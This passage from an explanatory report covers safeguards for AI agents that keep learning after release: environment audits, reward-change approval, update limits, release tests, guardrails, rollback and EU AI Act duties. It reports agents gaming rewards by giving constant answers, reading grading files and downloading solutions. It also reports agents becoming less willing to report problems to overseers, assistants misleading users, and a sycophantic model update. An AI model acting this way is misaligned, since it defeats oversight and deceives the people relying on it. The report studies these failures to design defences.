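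In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of test. They had trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, using 147 simulated environments with tasks ranging from programming to finance. They audited the environments before training but still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories (the stores of code behind the tasks) during the run. Some of the fixes addressed crashes or faulty grading rather than exploits. In 60 environments, the feedback or error messages revealed some form of the correct answer, and in 16, giving the same answer every time earned much of the available score.

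One of these tasks was to write a program that runs WebAssembly, a compact format for software. Printing "error" for every input earned 75% as many points as the best honest solution, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. The auditors therefore treated a large cluster at one score as one of the warning signs. They ran an audit every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. They also searched for attempts to read grading files, counted sessions lost to technical faults, and rebuilt what the three best sessions in each environment had produced. They confirmed each finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

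When researchers closed one loophole, agents often exploited another. In one set of programming tasks, agents could find the official solution in the stored history of the code. After the researchers removed it, agents downloaded the code or the solution from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged 0.58 points, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Zarov and colleagues conclude that a fix should enforce the property the designers want rather than block one route. For example, if the delivery firm's agent steers complaints to the telephone, the firm should count every further contact about the order, through any channel, rather than just add telephone calls to the count.

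Technical failures can also distort learning. If the payment system crashes mostly on large refunds and the firm scores each crash as zero, the agent learns to avoid large refunds. The firm should retry those cases or leave them out, provided the agent didn't cause the crash. Composer's invalid tool calls show why that condition matters.

*Avalon-M1* is good evidence that a review before training isn't enough, because many classes of fault were first noticed in the agents' behaviour. The researchers could let agents expose these faults in simulation. A support firm that relies on live training would discover them after they had harmed customers. With 10,000 cases a month, it would also need a month to fill the smallest of those audit rounds.

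#### Approving changes to the reward

A company should treat a change to the reward like the release of a new model. If the delivery firm lowers its weight on cost from 0.05 to 0.03, the best action changes from a voucher to a re-delivery. At 10,000 cases a month, this adds 30,000 euros in costs and 20 tonnes of carbon. New signals, filters, waiting times and instructions for a judge model also change the reward, even if the formula stays the same.

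*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes Facebook's Horizon platform, which makes such changes easier to inspect. Horizon, which the company has used to decide which notifications to send, logs separate business measures for each decision and combines them into a reward only at training time, using weights that its developers choose. The delivery firm could likewise store satisfaction, cost and carbon separately. Before anyone approves new weights, software could rescore last month's cases and list those where the preferred action changes.

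The person who approves a new score shouldn't belong to the team whose results it would improve. Even an independent approver can't tell from old records what the agent will do once it finds an action that nobody has logged.

### Limiting each update

Even with a sound reward, one round of training can change an agent too much. Developers usually penalize the agent for moving away from a reference model, and they can also cap the influence of individual records. Rawat reports that the developers of a YouTube recommender, which learns partly from videos that other systems chose, capped each record's importance weight at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, watch time fell by 0.52%.

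A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, so the firm may also want a hard limit on each update. It could reject any update whose KL divergence from the current version exceeds 0.01. The delivery agent's first update, with a divergence of 0.0025, would pass. But ten steps of that size in the same direction would cut apologies from 50% to 20% of cases. The divergence from the starting point would then be 0.23, more than 90 times that of one step. The firm therefore also needs to limit divergence from a fixed version whose behaviour people have examined.

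An average can also hide a drastic change in a few cases. If the agent's behaviour changes with a divergence of 0.68 in 1% of cases and not at all in the others, the average is 0.0068, which is under the limit. The simulated assistants that learned to mislead only 2% of users could stay under the limit for the same reason. Separate limits for each type of case help, as long as the firm can identify the types in advance. The limits also slow corrections that the firm wants, so someone must be able to approve an exception when, for example, the refund rules change.

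### Release by lower confidence bound

Suppose the firm now asks each customer whether it solved the problem, and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. In an A/B test with 10,000 cases per version, the old version averages 0.650 and the new one 0.655. With a standard deviation of 0.48, the standard error of the difference is

0.48 × √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) = 0.0068

and the one-sided 95% lower bound on the difference is

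0.005 − 1.645 × 0.0068 ≈ −0.006

The new version scored higher than the old one but could still be worse, though probably by no more than 0.006. The firm can therefore release it if the permitted loss is 0.01, but not if it is only 0.005.

The lower-bound rule requires evidence in favor of a new version before release, so a small test usually means no release. Some firms might instead block a version only if it is significantly worse. With 100 cases per version, they would block a release only if the measured loss were at least 0.11, so almost any version would pass a small test.

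The extra protection requires many more cases. With 10,000 cases per version and a permitted loss of 0.01, a new version that is exactly as good as the old one has only a 43% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 28,500 cases per version, or almost six months of the firm's traffic. A firm that wants to release every week has to permit a larger loss, and its managers should know that a loss of even 0.01 means another 100 unsolved problems a month.

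The 5% risk of error applies to a single test whose length is fixed in advance. If the firm tries 20 versions that are all 0.01 worse than the current one, it should expect one to pass. The risk also grows if the firm checks the results every day and releases the new version the first time the bound looks good enough.

Small losses can also add up. Ten releases that each lower satisfaction by 0.01 would take it from 0.65 to 0.55, even though each comparison with the previous version shows only a tolerable loss. A version that is truly 0.01 worse will rarely pass, but one that is 0.005 worse passes 18% of the time with 10,000 cases per version and 34% of the time with 28,500. The firm should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed older version, such as the one serving its holdback group, and limit the total loss. If new refund rules force it to replace that older version, it should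 add the loss so far to any loss measured against the replacement.

Off-policy evaluation can screen out weak candidates before such a test, but neither method helps if the firm measures the wrong thing. The GPT-4o update would probably have passed a check based on a lower bound for thumbs ratings. An overall bound is also weak evidence about small groups. If 500 of the 10,000 customers on each version belong to one group, the margin for that group is 0.05, so the test can't rule out a considerable loss for them.

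### Staged rollout and guardrails

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on a Thursday, finished on Friday, and knew by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as it should. A staged rollout gives a new version to a small share of users first and expands only if the results stay acceptable. This would have reduced the number of people affected only if the early stages had revealed the fault, and the small A/B test, which was an early stage of this kind, did not reveal it.

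The number of cases in a stage determines how likely a fault is to appear in it. If the delivery firm gives the new version 1% of its traffic for a week, it gets about 23 cases. A fault that affects one case in 20 has a 69% chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 2% chance. A month at 10% of traffic gives 1,000 cases and raises the rarer fault's chance to 63%. Staff can read every conversation in the first stage and a sample in later ones, where statistics become more useful.

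At each stage, the firm should check its guardrail metrics. It doesn't optimise these measures, but it blocks a release if they worsen too much. For a support agent, they might include false statements about payments, refusals of honest claims and total monthly emissions. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception before April 2025, but it used them more to track progress than to block a release. A measurement works as a guardrail only if the firm has agreed in advance what it will do about a bad result.

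The choice of measure matters too. Zarov and colleagues tested whether training made their agents less safe. At every point in training, at least 99% of simulated engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But in two of three scenarios, agents became persistently less likely to report problems to human overseers. A guardrail based on refusals alone would have missed this decline. The researchers suspect it happened because reporting earned no reward, but they haven't tested that explanation.

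More guardrails also mean more false alarms. If the firm has 20 independent guardrails and each has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless version, about 64% of harmless versions will trigger at least one. Staff may then get used to ignoring the alarms. A few measures tied to serious harm, each with a clear threshold, are probably more useful than a long list.

#### A guardrail for each action

Some systems apply a guardrail before every action. Rawat describes BCOOLER, which learned to run the cooling plants of two commercial sites. It didn't operate the equipment directly but chose targets for the existing controllers. For each possible action, several models predicted the sensor readings that had to stay within limits, and BCOOLER considered the action only if

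average prediction + α × disagreement between the models ≤ limit

where a larger α means more caution. Suppose a temperature must stay below 25 degrees, α is 2 and the average prediction is 24. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4, the result is 24.8 and the action is acceptable. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the result is 25.2 and BCOOLER rejects the action. When no action passed, the building's old control system took over.

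BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other in live tests of about three months each, while keeping comfort about as well as the old controllers did. The method suits cooling because the limits are numbers and the old controller is always available as a fallback. A support agent can use similar limits for payments, but its fallback is often a person, and a company that has dismissed most of its support workers no longer has that fallback. If the agent hands over 5% of 10,000 cases a month, the company needs enough staff to handle 500 conversations a month.

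### Rollback

OpenAI first responded to the faulty update by changing the model's system prompt late on Sunday, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling users back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Changing the prompt is faster than a rollback, but it leaves the faulty weights in place.

To roll back quickly, the delivery firm has to keep the previous version ready to run, along with its instructions and tool settings. It should also decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback, such as a repeat-contact rate above 15% over 500 cases. Otherwise managers will argue about the threshold while customers are using the faulty version. If the firm releases a new version every five hours and takes two days to notice a fault, nine more versions may already have followed the one that introduced it, and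 developers will first have to find the last version without the fault.

Restoring the old weights doesn't recover money already paid out or change what customers have come to expect. If the agent stores memories, the older version will read what the faulty one wrote, so the firm should delete those entries or revert them to their earlier state. The firm should also exclude the faulty version's ratings from training until it understands them, and correct the reward before training resumes. Otherwise, the loop will probably produce the same fault again.

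### Should a deployed agent keep learning?

All of these checks slow the loop down, and some researchers think deployed agents already learn too little. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that an agent should never stop learning if it can't find the best policy during training but still receives a trustworthy reward after release. Their reason is that drift makes a fixed agent worse until people notice and retrain it. They want agents to decide for themselves when and how to update.

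Besides Cursor's autocomplete model, their main commercial example is Lyft, the ride-hailing company. In 2021, Lyft deployed a system that kept learning from the results of matching drivers with riders. According to Behdin and colleagues, it let drivers complete millions more rides a year and raised annual revenue by over $30 million. Before the global rollout, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new policies over time. These suit a marketplace because sending a driver to one rider makes that driver unavailable to the next, so two policies running side by side would affect each other's results.

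Rawat finds that production systems confine reinforcement learning to a narrow component. At DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, an existing program assigns drivers every two seconds, and the learner only estimates the long-run values this program uses. In Meta's advertising auctions, the learner adjusts the settings of an existing bidding controller, and only the adjusted controller goes live. Documented gains over established systems are typically about 1% or 2%, while gains in simulations and historical tests range from tens of percent to more than 100%.

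These two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the first concerns how often an agent learns and the second concerns how much of it changes. Lyft's system learns continually but updates only a set of value estimates. DiDi's system also learns often, in a loop of about ten seconds. The survey's findings don't prove that broader learning would fail, since companies may not have tried it or may not have published the results. Its review of field deployments also largely leaves out language models. Cursor's Composer is a counterexample, because live training can change all its weights.

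The argument that continual learning is also safer seems weaker. Behdin and colleagues say that fixed agents either degrade or need human intervention, and that both carry risks. A frozen agent can become unsafe, for example when the law on refunds changes. But human intervention also ended the GPT-4o episode and corrected Composer's needless questions.

Behdin and colleagues' condition that the reward can be trusted excludes more systems than they suggest. They list click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback. A company can record these accurately and still have a poor proxy for what its users need, as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings from real users. They do recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy for when the learner behaves unexpectedly, which would reduce the risk.

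The delivery firm could let the agent learn often but limit what each update can change. Each night, software could update its estimates of how well apologies, vouchers and re-deliveries work for each type of case. The language model's weights would stay fixed until the next reviewed release, and the payment system would enforce the identity checks whatever the agent learned. A bad nightly update could then make the agent choose the wrong remedy but couldn't teach it to lie about a payment. The agent would be slower to learn better ways of explaining a decision, but that seems acceptable for a firm with only 10,000 cases a month.

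### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for high-risk systems, including some that keep learning. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), some high-risk systems are regulated products or safety components of them. Others have a listed purpose in one of eight areas, such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. CERRE, a think tank, received support or input for this work from members including Apple and Microsoft.

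Many support agents, including one that handles spoiled orders, fall outside these areas. An agent that assesses customers' credit or ranks job applicants would usually be covered. Because the classification depends on purpose, a system can become high-risk even if its software doesn't change. For example, if the delivery firm started using its support agent to evaluate employees for promotion, the firm would probably take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

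Three articles matter most for learning loops. Article 15, in the text adopted in 2024, covers accuracy and robustness. It says that providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must mitigate any such feedback loop. The agent that keeps checking the same district for false claims has this kind of loop.

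The European Commission's *Article 43*, in wording that predates the 2026 amendments, requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification to a high-risk system. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements. Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes. For most of the listed areas, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

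The 2024 text of *Article 72* (Springlex, 2024) requires providers to monitor their systems after release by actively collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this monitoring is important for dealing promptly with risks from systems that keep learning.

It isn't always clear which updates are substantial. CERRE gives the example of an employer that regularly retrains a hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift its accuracy across demographic groups. In another example, the employer changes the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings, which may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Whether an update is substantial depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, and CERRE wants official guidelines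 with worked cases. A provider could probably define the permitted changes with the same tools used to constrain a support agent, such as a cap on each update and a minimum accuracy for every group. Adding video interviews as a new data source would then clearly fall outside the permitted changes.

Live experiments also need care, because the Act's exemption for research and testing before a system reaches the market does not cover testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate regulated route for such testing. CERRE notes that the boundary is uncertain for common practices such as A/B tests of a new version.

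Providers have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. The EU adopted an amendment on 8 July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review reports that duties for the listed areas moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems in regulated products.

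The delay doesn't affect the transparency duties in Article 50, which cover ordinary support agents and, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, so an instruction to hide that fact, like the one Meituan's researchers gave their test agent, would be hard to defend in the EU.
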